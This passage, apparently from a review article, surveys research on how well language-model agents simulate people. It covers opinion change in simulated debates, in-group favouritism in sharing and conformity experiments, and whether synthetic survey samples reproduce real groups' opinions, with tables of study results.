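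The first rating mattered much more. When the models had to guess it from the rest of the persona, all six guessed too few strong opinions. Their second ratings then also differed significantly from people's on average, even for the five models that had passed before. Unsurprisingly, someone's opinion before reading three short comments is a good guide to their opinion afterwards. But Pohl and colleagues point out that simulations of social media commonly give agents random starting opinions, so these simulations contain errors from the first round.

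*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems on political subjects. The study used 12 open models to simulate 341 people. These people had rated statements about immigration or about oil and fuel, seen other people's ratings and then had a chance to revise their own. The personas contained only demographic and personality details, and the models produced their own starting ratings. The best model's ratings correlated with the real ones at just 0.31.

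The agents then changed their ratings more than people did. With 11 of the 12 models, they also followed those around them more closely than people did, and the difference was significant for eight. But these agents started from the wrong opinions, so the experiment can't show how they would have reacted if they had started from the right ones. Two thirds of the statements were false, so the starting ratings also depended partly on the model's factual knowledge.

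### Real conversations in groups of four

Pohl and colleagues wanted participants who might change their minds, so they avoided topics closely tied to people's identities and used ones such as penalty shootouts. The participants all lived in one country, and they read comments without being able to reply. The results may therefore not apply to two partisans arguing about abortion.

For *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) recorded conversations among 2,788 Americans, in 697 groups of four, on 107 topics, including abortion and Donald Trump's ability to deal with China. Participants first gave a private opinion on a six-point scale and explained it. In each of three rounds, they wrote a short public post and chatted for four minutes with a different member of the group. They then gave a final private opinion. To simulate the groups, the researchers prompted each language-model agent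 with one participant's demographic details, starting opinion, explanation and first post. The agents held the rest of the conversations among themselves.

The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the four opinions in a group, which is zero when everyone agrees. This table shows how much the standard deviation of private opinions changed in groups kept out of the training data. The last column is for models fine-tuned on other participants' messages.

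| Group members | Change in disagreement | Change after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | −0.10 | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.34 | −0.06 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.48 | −0.22 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | −0.58 | −0.08 |

Real groups ended almost as divided as they began, while disagreement fell three to six times as much in the original models' groups. The results for public posts were less uniform. On one set of topics, Llama's groups converged about as much as people's (−0.10 compared with −0.11). These three models are small by current standards.

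Real participants also tended to move toward their partner's opinion, but Llama agents did so too strongly. Reminding agents of their starting opinions reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, since the agents in the table had those opinions in the prompt throughout. When Chuang and colleagues removed the starting opinion and first post from GPT-4o-mini's prompt, the loss of disagreement in private opinions rose from 0.32 to 0.59.

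Jang and colleagues compared simulated agents with participants in a 2017 Korean public consultation on two nuclear reactors. They built the agents from the survey records of 498 respondents. The agents reproduced neither the participants' starting opinions nor the way those opinions changed. Unlike the agents in *DEBATE*, which gave too much weight to what others said, these agents gave little weight to arguments attributed to other participants.

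### Errors that carry over between rounds

After its first round, a social media simulation works from opinions that the model produced. Pohl and colleagues found that the models did badly when they started from their own guesses, so they expect the simulation to become less and less like the people it represents. They call this *simulation drift*. It differs from an agent's drift away from its assigned opinion, because an agent that never changed its mind would also become unrealistic if the real person changed theirs. They tested only one round, so this is a prediction.

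The errors needn't grow forever. As a simple illustration, let e be the average error after a round, ρ the share of it that survives into the next round, and b the new error that each round adds:

$$e_{t+1} = \rho e_t + b$$

If each round adds an error b of 0.1 and 80% of the old error remains, the total error grows from 0.1 to 0.18, then 0.24, and eventually levels off at 0.5, five times the error of a single round. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) describes this kind of error, which settles at a constant bias. Researchers who only check whether a simulation becomes unstable will miss it.

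*DEBATE* provides some direct evidence that errors accumulate over a simulated conversation. In an easier version of the task, agents continued conversations from the real participants' messages instead of earlier simulated ones, and their errors were consistently smaller, even after fine-tuning. However, the real messages included later posts by the person the agent was playing. Some of the advantage must have come from seeing those posts, so the gap between the two versions overstates the harm from accumulated errors.

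Interaction can also produce errors that no test of individual answers would reveal. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which two players each choose 0 or 1 at random and then choose again. The first player always repeats their choice. The second player does the same unless they can see the first player's choice, in which case a human copies it and the model does the opposite. Each player still chooses 1 half the time, so the model's answers match people's when looked at individually. But showing the choice raises the rate of matching between players from 50% to 100% among people and lowers it to zero in the simulation.

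Zheng and colleagues then tested models on 30 classic social experiments. The best model scored 0.847 when it only had to predict the direction of an effect, but 0.453 when its agents had to produce the effect by acting it out. Simulations did worse on experiments with longer chains of cause and effect. This may be because errors accumulate, but such experiments may also be harder to simulate for other reasons.

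### The default position or the middle of the scale

The surplus of neutral answers that Pohl and colleagues found could reflect a pull toward the middle of the scale, or toward the models' default positions if those are close to neutral on these mild topics. The results don't show what those defaults are, because every prompt included a persona or a starting opinion. The models may also have been hedging, since a forecaster who is unsure how someone will answer can often reduce the expected error by guessing near the middle.

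One result is hard to explain by a pull toward the middle of the scale alone. Gemini agents shown the statement in favour of a universal basic income began with average support of 0.39 and ended at −0.15, on the other side of neutral. Those shown the opposite statement only moved from 0.61 to 0.56. A simple pull toward zero would have lowered the second figure more and wouldn't have pushed the first below zero. Real people's support fell by similar amounts with either wording (0.43 and 0.36). In an example from *DEBATE*, one participant distrusted the mainstream news throughout, while the Llama agent playing that person announced "a change of heart" and went from 1 to 6, the opposite end of the scale. Neither result shows that the default position caused the change, because the comments or the other speakers could have moved the agents.

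Researchers could start to settle this with the *DEBATE* data, which are public and include participants' parties. They would first ask each model for its default position on every topic, using several neutral prompts. They could then fit a formula similar to the one Brockers and colleagues used, but to each agent's error, meaning its final opinion minus the real person's:

$$\text{error}_i = \beta_1(b - x_i) + \beta_2(3.5 - x_i) + \beta_3(p_i - x_i)$$

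Here x is the person's starting opinion, b is the model's default, 3.5 is the middle of the six-point scale and p is the average starting opinion of the person's partners. The three β values measure how much more strongly the default, the middle of the scale and the partners' average pull the agent than they pull the real person. The most useful cases would be partisan topics on which people start between the default and the middle of the scale, because those two then pull in opposite directions.

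Everyone in *DEBATE* took part in a conversation. A new study would therefore also need Republicans and Democrats who rate the same topics twice without having a conversation, so that they can be compared with agents who have nobody to argue with.

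## Do models favour their own group?

People tend to favour their own groups, so simulated people should too, by about the same amount. Researchers have looked for this favouritism in the sentences models write, in whose answers agents accept and in how agents share out points. The findings vary widely with the task. In recent experiments, some leading models gave nearly everything they could to a group with an arbitrary name, while others treated both groups exactly alike.

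### Sentences about "us" and "them"

The best-known study is by Hu and colleagues, who had models complete sentences beginning "We are" and "They are". Their preprint covered 56 models, and the version published in *Nature Computational Science* in 2024 covers 77. The pooled results of 93% for positive sentences and 115% for negative ones come from 56 models that could complete the prompts without added context. Many chatbots gave nearly the same sentence every time when prompted with so few words, so the researchers first showed them a random sentence from the web.

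Each model had to produce at least 1,000 usable sentences of each kind. A sentiment classifier, a smaller language model trained to judge tone, labelled every sentence positive, neutral or negative. Hu and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta_1 G + \beta_2 V + \beta_3 L$$

Here p is the probability that a sentence is positive, and G is 1 for a "We are" sentence and 0 for a "They are" sentence. V is the variety of the sentence's vocabulary and L is its length. Including V and L makes it less likely that a difference in writing quality will be mistaken for a difference in attitude. A second regression did the same for negative sentences, with the groups reversed.

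The odds ratio, $e^{\beta_1}$, was 1.93 for positive sentences. Hu and colleagues describe this as "93% more likely to be positive", which is easy to misread. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If 30% of "They are" sentences were positive, their odds would be 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. The odds for "We are" sentences would be 1.93 times as high, or about 0.83, which means that 45% of them would be positive. Someone who took "93% more likely" literally would expect 58%.

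Of the 56 models, 52 wrote more positively about "we" and 50 wrote more negatively about "they". Larger models wrote very slightly more negatively about "they" but no more positively about "we". *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (2026) found similar gaps in Chinese. In that study, instruction tuning often narrowed the gap in tone, but the gap in toxic language was more persistent, so a chatbot can look unbiased on one measure and not on another.

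These results don't show how an agent would treat anybody. The models had nothing to hand out and nobody to believe or disbelieve, so a model that wrote warmly about "us" could still divide money fairly. The prompt "They are" also doesn't specify who "they" are, and often the completions aren't about a rival group. One model wrote that "they" were in the business of collecting a fee for research. Another wrote an apology from a company, which the classifier counted as a negative sentence about the ingroup. Ten other ways of scoring tone gave broadly the same results, but better scoring of tone wouldn't show whom a sentence is about. Hu and colleagues call their measure a simplified view of a complex phenomenon.

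### Web text as a human baseline

To compare the models with people, Hu and colleagues took "We are" and "They are" sentences from four collections of web text used to train language models. Favouritism was weaker in this text than in the models' pooled sentences. Individually, however, 44 of the 56 models did not differ significantly from the text in warmth toward "us", and 42 did not differ significantly in hostility toward "them".

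The comparison is a good test of whether models exaggerate the favouritism in their training text, and most of them don't. It is less useful for testing whether models resemble people. Developers train base models to reproduce this kind of text, so a close match is expected if the training works. Many of the positive sentences that begin "We are" also probably come from companies and clubs introducing themselves online, and these are poor evidence of how an individual Republican talks about Democrats.

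The text used to train a model greatly affects how much it favours its own group. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned 12 versions of three older model families on tweets by American partisans. The odds of a positive sentence were 86% higher after "We are" than after "They are" before fine-tuning, and 361% higher afterwards. If 30% of "They are" sentences were positive in both cases, the share for "We are" would rise from 44% to 66%. The odds of a negative sentence were 83% higher after "They are" than after "We are" before fine-tuning, and 550% higher afterwards. A small model trained on Republican tweets wrote, "They are the evil Democrats who have failed America."

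The researchers then removed the tweets' positive sentences about "us" and negative sentences about "them" before training. The same small model had about as much favouritism as it did before any training on tweets, or less. This is good evidence that models learn this favouritism from text, and that a developer can increase or reduce it by choosing the training text. It also means that a simulation of angry partisans needs a different baseline from a simulation of the general public.

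Hu and colleagues also analysed 25,395 sentences from real conversations with chatbots. For the models, the odds of a positive sentence were 80% higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 57% higher after "They are". For the users, the figures were 86% and 158%. However, a chatbot often writes on somebody else's behalf. If a user asks for a company's web page, the "We are" sentences will praise the company. The models' results also differed between the two collections of conversations. According to the preprint, the odds of a negative sentence after "They are" were 40% higher in the collection that contained only ChatGPT conversations and 78% higher in the one that covered 25 models.

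### Agents with a party

Assigning a model an identity makes it clearer which group is its own. In *Persona Setting Pitfall*, Dong, Chin and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4o that it was a Republican or a Democrat and asked how far it agreed with six conservative and six liberal statements. The model rated each statement 100 times on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree).

| Assigned identity | Average agreement with conservative statements | Average agreement with liberal statements |
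|---|---|---|
| None | −1.53 | 2.43 |
| Republican | 0.90 | −0.54 |
| Democrat | −2.54 | 2.84 |

Dong and colleagues define ingroup bias as the rise in agreement with the assigned party's statements, and outgroup bias as the fall in agreement with the other party's. Ingroup and outgroup bias were 2.43 and 2.97 for the Republican, and 0.41 and 1.02 for the Democrat. The researchers conclude that outgroup bias is at least as strong as ingroup bias. The Democratic figures are weak evidence for that, because GPT-4o's default agreement with liberal statements was already so close to the top of the scale that it could rise by only 0.57.

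A bigger problem is that disagreeing with a party's policies isn't the same as disliking its supporters. The prompts also gave the model beliefs to hold. The Republican prompt, for instance, included the belief that the government should provide fewer services and leave more to the free market. When Dong and colleagues removed either the belief or the party's name, the pattern was similar but much weaker. The experiment shows that GPT-4o can take on a party's opinions, including its opposition to the other side's, but not whether an agent given the Republican prompt would treat a Democrat worse than a Republican.

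### Believing one's own side

In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to behaviour. An agent with a persona first answered a multiple-choice question alone. It then saw answers from two other agents, one with a similar persona and one with a very different one, and chose a final answer. Lei and colleagues counted only cases in which the first answer was correct. In the basic test, both of the other agents gave wrong answers.

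GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B all switched to the similar agent's wrong answer more often than to the dissimilar agent's. The gap grew as the two personas differed more in their similarity to the agent choosing between them. When agents were shown only one wrong answer, the same answer was also more persuasive if it came from a similar agent. When one of the two agents was right, accuracy rose much more if it was the similar one. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 largely ignored correct answers from dissimilar agents.

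The gap almost disappeared when the researchers hid the personas. This confirms that the persona descriptions caused the gap, but it was to be expected, since an agent that can't see the personas can't tell which one resembles its own. It doesn't explain why resemblance makes an answer more convincing. The agent may be loyal to its own kind, or it may treat resemblance as a sign of reliability. For example, a chemist has good reason to believe another chemist over a florist on a question about acids. Lei and colleagues found more favouritism on harder questions, which fits the second explanation, because an agent that is less sure of the answer has a greater need for clues about whom to believe.

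Arbitrary groups rule out that explanation, because membership of "Group Blue" has nothing to do with chemistry. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, told 12 open models that they belonged to Group Blue and showed them the same wrong answer from seven others, who were either all Blue or all Green. The table compares how often the models adopted the wrong answer with the results of Abrams and colleagues' 1990 experiment on people.

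| Source of the wrong answer | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| No groups mentioned | 32% | 13.3% |
| Own group | 58% | 16.4% |
| Other group | 8% | 4.2% |

Group labels shifted conformity in the same directions in these models as in people, but the models resembled people much more closely in discounting outsiders than in following insiders. An outgroup label cut conformity by about two thirds in the models and three quarters in people. An ingroup label raised it by less than a quarter in the models and about four fifths in people. The comparison is rough, because the models answered nine sets of questions, some of them difficult, while the people faced a group whose answer was obviously wrong.

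In another test, one participant gave the correct answer. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments with people, a single ally of this kind cut the rate of wrong answers from about 32% to 5.5%. In the models, the effect depended on which group the ally came from. When the agent's own group was wrong and someone from the other group was right, agents went along with their group 21.4% of the time, up from 16.7% without the ally (averages over three kinds of group). This increase is hard to explain if the agents were looking for reliable information.

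Soffer and colleagues also had the models reason step by step before answering, as many current models do by default. Wrong answers fell to 6.7% when no groups were mentioned. The rates were 8.0% with a Blue majority and 4.8% with a Green one, so group labels still had a small effect. Simulations that save money by asking for immediate answers may therefore show more group favouritism than they would if the models reasoned first.

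### Sharing points, with and without a cost

All of these agents judged statements or answers. Other experiments, some lasting many rounds, have given agents choices similar to those of Tajfel's teenagers, who handed out money. In *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents* (Lee, 2026), 20 agents from groups called Kappa and Tilon interacted for 500 turns. On each turn, an agent met another at random and chose an action, such as complimenting, cooperating with, criticising or gossiping to it. These actions changed a trust score between 0 and 1, which the agents could see.

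Agents trusted both groups equally when they couldn't see the groups, but when they could, all six of the small open models tested came to trust their own group more, by between 0.014 and 0.100. Limiting how often agents could use the most generous actions made the gap smaller. This is weak evidence against the older theory that scarcity turns groups against each other, because the limit applied to each agent separately, so the groups weren't competing for anything. Fewer generous actions also meant fewer chances for a gap to build up.

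Lee's agents could see both the group labels and a growing record of who had treated them well, so either could have sustained the favouritism. Chen (2026) separated the effects of the two in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*. Eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold, played ten rounds of a sharing game. In each round, every agent divided ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other. Each agent then made a series of single decisions, with the record of the game either included in its prompt or left out, and the group labels either visible or hidden.

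Favouritism, F, is the number of points an agent gives to the member of its own group minus the number it gives to the other candidate. It can range from −10 to 10. Chen then defines two effects:

$$\text{label effect} = F(\text{label, no history}) - F(\text{no label, no history})$$

$$\text{history effect} = F(\text{label, history}) - F(\text{label, no history})$$

The game came in two versions. In one, the agent had to give away all ten points and was told that it would receive nothing either way. In the other, it could keep some of the points, so being generous had a cost. Chen ran both on 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models. These are some of the results:

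| Model | Label effect, giving is free | Label effect, giving is costly | History effect, giving is free | History effect, giving is costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 3.80 | 1.81 | 1.78 | 2.45 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 | 0.76 | 5.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 1.91 | 4.45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
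| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

When GPT-5.6 Terra could not keep any points for itself, the label alone led it to give its own group almost everything. When it could keep points, the label effect fell from 9.57 to 2.25. The effect also fell in all 12 OpenAI models where it had been above 3. Chen concludes that models are invited to act out their group membership when they choose between two groups with nothing to lose, and that they mostly stop when they would have to give up points. Small changes in the prompt support this. Deleting the reminder that the agent would receive nothing cut the share of all-or-nothing splits from more than half to a quarter.

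Part of the fall is arithmetic, though. An agent that keeps some of its points has fewer to divide, so the gap between the two candidates shrinks even if the agent is as partial as before. In the tests of wording, agents that could keep points kept about four of them, and the label effect was about 2.6. If they favoured neither side when the labels were hidden, they must have split the other six points about 4.3 to 1.7, giving their own group 72%, although Chen describes the split as almost even. With nothing kept, GPT-4.1 mini's effect of 6.23 means a share of 81%. Measured by these shares, being able to keep points reduced favouritism only modestly. Researchers should report both how much agents give away and how they divide it.

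### What the agents had seen

The history effect, by contrast, was larger when giving left the giver worse off. Ten rounds of play then added between about 3.5 and 8 points of favouritism in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. The effect grew with the number of rounds before levelling off, and it extended to newcomers whom the agents knew only by their group label. It had been small when giving was free, largely because the label had already pushed favouritism near its maximum.

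These figures also mix favouritism with generosity. Agents with no history kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points, while nearly all those with a history kept no more than 2.8, which left them more to give to the ingroup. Chen's best evidence avoids this problem. Chen wrote the ten rounds of history rather than letting the agents play them, then hid the labels and measured favouritism toward named individuals in the costly version.

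| Model | Each group favoured itself | Everyone split evenly | The agent's group favoured the other | The candidate from the agent's group was stingy, the outsider generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

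All 18 models favoured the other side after a history in which their own group had done so (third column). Greater generosity can't explain this reversal, because it could only make an existing preference look larger. If the agents were attached to their group for its own sake, they should also have kept some preference for it after everybody had split evenly, but most kept almost none.

In the last column, the groups favoured themselves as usual, but the candidate from the agent's own group had been mean to the agent and the outside candidate had been kind. The stronger models rewarded the outsider, while the four smallest, including GPT-4.1 mini, still sided with their group. Chen also gave the candidates new names so that agents couldn't connect them with the record. With the labels hidden as well, favouritism fell to about zero on nearly every model, so the apparent group preference without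 labels came from agents recognising individuals.

Chen calls this conformity, meaning that agents do what they have seen their group do. But repaying favours would produce much of the same behaviour. In the games that agents actually played, each agent's record listed only the points it had given and received, so the same entries showed both a norm of favouring one's own group and who had been generous to the agent. Agents that preferred newcomers with the same label could then have been making a reasonable guess that those newcomers would be generous too.

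Two results support conformity, rather than repaying favours, as the explanation. Most models took sides even when their scripted history contained only their own past choices, so they had no favours to repay. And when agents had moved to a different group, 14 of the 15 OpenAI models favoured strangers from the new group over strangers from the old one, which gratitude to the old group would not explain. GPT-6 Astra hardly reacted to its own past choices (0.23) but reacted strongly to other agents' choices (4.96), which is consistent with either copying those agents or repaying them.

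The size of these effects depends on the prompt, especially in weaker models. When Chen rewrote the prompt as plain prose, the history effect on GPT-4.1 mini fell from 3.77 to −0.10. Chen makes the full claim only for the nine stronger models, where the effect stayed above 2 under all four wordings.

### Agents that split evenly

GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies after live games, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 behaved similarly. The further people depart from an even split, the worse these models are as stand-ins for them.

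*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) takes a baseline from earlier research on people: in minimal groups, the ingroup's lead over the outgroup is about 35% of everything handed out. With ten points, that is a lead of 3.5, or a split of 6.75 to 3.25. This baseline should be compared with the results from Chen's free version of the game, because Tajfel's teenagers couldn't keep any money for themselves either. The free version may be a poor guide to what agents do when something is at stake, but it is closer to the experiment in which people showed favouritism.

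On that comparison, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 favour their own group by about 3.5 points too little, and GPT-5.6 Terra by about six points too much. On average, an agent that always splits evenly is therefore a better stand-in for a person than Terra is. GPT-4o (3.80) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (3.62) come closest, although neither is among the most capable models. Even a model that matched the average exactly could fail to reproduce how people behave. If 35 agents out of 100 gave everything to their own group and the other 65 split evenly, the average lead would also be 3.5, but the pattern would look little like Tajfel's results, because his participants weighed fairness against the wish to be ahead. The strength of the effect also differs between countries, and a model that gives every persona the same split can't reproduce that.

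An even split is a bigger problem in a long simulation. Because every GPT-6 Astra agent began by sharing fairly, no agent ever saw a group favour itself, and the whole society stayed fair, so a researcher could not use it to study how divisions grow. People who started with a lead of 3.5 for their own group might well have become more divided.

Giving the agents a past brings out favouritism in some models. After a scripted history of favouritism, GPT-6 Astra favoured its own group about as strongly as GPT-4.1 mini did. Claude Opus 5.5 barely did (0.83), although it copied its group's generosity to outsiders (−3.23). A simulation built on Claude Opus 5.5 could show groups reconciling but would understate how they turn against each other.

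The agents in Chen's experiments had no persona apart from the name of their group, so the experiments didn't test whether GPT-6 Astra would behave differently as, say, a Republican van driver sharing money with a Democrat. Personas can matter a great deal in such tasks. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B most often responded to Bose's minimal-group task by refusing it, but it refused far less when given a one-sentence persona, whether agreeable or disagreeable. A study that discards refusals measures favouritism only in the remaining replies, which may come disproportionately from some conditions.

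### Identity or imitation

Social identity theory holds that people favour their own group because their self-image depends partly on it. A model could show the same bias for other reasons, such as reproducing the expected result of a famous experiment or copying behaviour in its prompt.

Bose uses Asch's conformity test to show how strong the first of these can be. The model had to say which line matched another after several scripted participants had all given the same wrong answer. When the prompt presented this as a routine group task, gpt-oss-120B never followed the others. When the prompt said it was a replication of Asch's experiment, the model followed them 83.3% of the time, sometimes stating the correct answer before giving the wrong one. With strings of invented symbols instead of lines, the figure was 39.2%. Two Llama models hardly conformed in either case. The mention of Asch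 may have worked partly as a hint about what to do, but either way the model wasn't yielding to group pressure.

Recognition can't explain everything in Chen's results. A model that was only reproducing text about minimal groups from its training data would favour its own side whatever the history, but these models switched sides when their group did. Recognition could still plausibly explain the effect of a group label alone, which was largest when the task most resembled the published experiments.

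Chen's agents also differed from people in two ways, which is evidence against a humanlike identity. Social identity theory predicts that members of a low-status group will try to join a better one if they can. Chen offered agents in rich, middling and poor groups a free move, 2,304 times in all. Eight of the 15 models never accepted, and six more accepted at most 10% of the time. People often judge a cheat from their own group more harshly than one from outside it, but several models judged the insider more leniently.

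Other results fit either account. When members of its own group turned on an agent, its stated attachment to the group became negative in every model. If the rest of the group publicly reprimanded the culprits, that usually repaired the damage better than an apology or the return of the points. On GPT-5.6 Terra, favouritism eventually recovered to 9.3 after a reprimand and 6.1 after an apology, compared with 2.3 when nobody did anything. Chen's explanation is that the agent learns the group's norm from the reprimand, but a reprimand would probably also reassure a person who cared about belonging.

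Better experiments could distinguish copying from repaying favours. In one test, an agent would see other members of its group favouring one another, while both groups treated the agent itself alike. An agent that copies its group would then favour that group, while one that repays favours would share evenly between the two groups. In the reverse test, everyone else would share fairly among themselves, but the agent's own group would be especially generous to it.

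The choices given to agents also need to change. When an agent has to divide exactly ten points between two groups, every point for one group is a point less for the other, so the result can't show whether the agent favours a higher score for its own group or a bigger lead over the other. A choice like the one in Tajfel's experiments separates the two: the agent's own group gets 12 points and the other group 11, or its own group gets 11 and the other 9. An agent that has only learned to be generous to its own group should choose the first option. Choosing the second would be a sign of the competitive motive that Tajfel and Turner describe, provided the wording and materials are unfamiliar enough that the model can't simply be repeating Tajfel's result.

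To test whether the agents' copying is a fault in the simulation, people would have to play the same games with the same histories. Real participants also follow the norms around them, and some might favour the other side after watching their own group do it. If they did so as readily as the agents, copying would be part of an accurate simulation. The comparison should include the first choice, before anyone has a history to copy, because Tajfel's participants already favoured their own group at that point.

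## Do simulated members of a group answer as the real group does?

Simulated Republicans might treat Democrats exactly as real Republicans do and still hold opinions that few real Republicans share. Pollsters and campaigns care mostly about the opinions, because they use silicon samples to learn what each group thinks. In several tests, the results for groups were much less accurate than the overall results. Some researchers find that simulated groups differ from each other too much (exaggeration), and others find that they differ too little (usually called *compression*). Both are distinct from flattening, which concerns differences within a group.

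### How a correct topline can hide wrong groups

If real support for a policy is 60% in one group and 40% in another of equal size, a simulation that puts it at 90% and 10% still gets the overall figure of 50% right. A researcher who checks only the overall figure will find no error.

To see what went wrong, count support as 1 and opposition as 0. The variance of all the answers then splits into a part between the groups and a part within them:

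$$p(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{g}(p_g - p)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{g}p_g(1-p_g)$$

Here p is the topline and p with the subscript g is the level of support in each group.

| | Real people | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Support in the two groups | 60% and 40% | 90% and 10% |
| Topline | 50% | 50% |
| Variance between groups | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Variance within groups | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Total variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |
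| Share of variance explained by group | 4% | 64% |

On a yes-or-no question, the total variance in answers depends only on the topline, the overall share who say yes. A simulation that gets the topline right can therefore exaggerate differences between groups only by flattening differences within them. Questions with a scale of answers don't have this constraint. If everybody moves toward the middle of a seven-point scale, differences shrink both within groups (flattening) and between them (compression).

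### Early evidence of caricature

In 2023 Cheng and colleagues proposed CoMPosT, a method for measuring caricature in simulations. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, say it scores how well a simulation captures variation between individuals and how much it amplifies particular traits. These scores are closely related to flattening and exaggeration, but the method applies to free text instead of survey answers.

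In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT personas copied from real respondents to the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies and asked it to rate groups on feeling thermometers, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The average ratings were close to the real ones, but the simulated ratings varied too little and overstated the polarisation between partisans. ChatGPT did worse when the personas left out party and ideology. Regressions, which estimate how strongly each trait goes with an answer when the other traits stay the same, often gave different results on the simulated data than on the real data. A political scientist could therefore have got a wrong answer about whether age or churchgoing predicts warmth toward a party, even though the averages were nearly right. Shor and colleagues complain that later papers have generally cited the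 study as a success because of those averages.

Models have also misrepresented groups' opinions on subjects other than politics. *Diverse, but Divisive* (2024) describes models that exaggerated the difference between men's and women's opinions about the harms of misinformation.

### Republicans and Democrats in newer models

The Pew Research Center's September 2026 test of digital twins found a similar pattern, along with large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that the simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. A review, *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), describes what is probably the same test. It covered nearly 300 questions from three recent questionnaires, and the simulated share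 for each answer was off by about 12 percentage points on average.

Pew's two findings probably come at least partly from different questions. If 97% of all simulated people give the same answer, two groups of equal size can be at most six points apart (100% and 94%). A simulation that gives nearly everyone the same answer on some questions will therefore erase real differences there, even if it exaggerates differences on others.

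Shor and colleagues give more detail on party. They had each model answer 30 policy questions from the 2021 Cooperative Election Study as each of the 17,673 respondents in their sample. The table shows some models' median error in the level of support, in percentage points.

| Model | Everyone | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.5 | 11.7 | 11.2 | 30.0 |
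| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.7 | 20.0 | 13.6 | 33.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.7 | 11.8 | 15.2 | 24.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 8.4 | 12.4 | 15.7 | 23.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.9 | 10.4 | 11.2 | 29.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 9.7 | 10.9 | 20.7 | 19.0 |

Gemini 3 Flash had some of the most accurate overall (topline) estimates but some of the least accurate for Democrats and Republicans. The two parties' errors almost certainly ran in opposite directions on many issues and cancelled out, as in the example of the two groups. The median error was larger for Republicans than for Democrats in every model that Shor and colleagues report.

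They also placed respondents on a single political scale based on all 30 answers. Of 27 models, 26 put the two parties further apart than they really were. The gap was 94% too large with GPT-5 mini, 256% with Claude 3 Haiku and 271% with Grok 4.1 Fast. The median excess was 120% for small models but about 260% for large ones and for those that companies run in the cloud. Simulated Republicans were more conservative than real ones, whereas Republican agents became more moderate in the debates run by Taubenfeld and colleagues. A simulated society could therefore start out too polarised, then become too agreeable as its members debate.

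Other studies also found that models are less accurate at simulating conservatives. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) compares predictions by Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini with individuals' answers. On a question about vaccine safety, all three models were less accurate for Republicans than for Democrats. Of six characteristics, only party was associated with larger errors in every model when the others were held constant. This doesn't prove that the models misunderstood Republicans as a group, because individuals are harder to predict when members of their group disagree more with each other. On a second question, the differences between groups were smaller.

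Münker (2025), in *Political Bias in LLMs*, gave open models political personas and a standard questionnaire about moral values. The personas' answers correlated only weakly with those of real people, and conservative personas matched real conservatives especially badly. The same persona also gave inconsistent answers when Münker repeated the questionnaire. This kind of variation can make a simulated sample look diverse, but it doesn't reflect disagreement between people who each hold a fairly steady view.

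After three discouraging studies, Verasight built the strongest synthetic poll it could, and still found systematic errors when it split the results by group.

### Simulated groups and the survey average

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) found that three leading models, answering survey questions as particular social groups, were less accurate than the simplest guess, which is to assign every group the survey's average answer. The groups were defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. The questions came from ten high-quality surveys in the United States and Canada and covered health, employment, crime, politics, technology, education and values.

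A model can predict groups' answers less accurately than the real overall average does, even if it correctly places each group above or below that average. Suppose the model gets the overall average right but multiplies each group's distance from it by k. Its error for a group is then |k − 1| times the real distance, while the error from using the average is the real distance itself, so the model does worse whenever k is above 2. In the example of the two groups, k is 4, so the simulation is off by 30 points for each group, while the average is off by only 10. A model that only compressed the differences, with k between 0 and 1, would always do better than the average. Ratto's models must therefore have more than doubled some differences, reversed some, or got the overall average wrong. They rarely reproduced which groups differed most, so exaggeration can't be the whole explanation.

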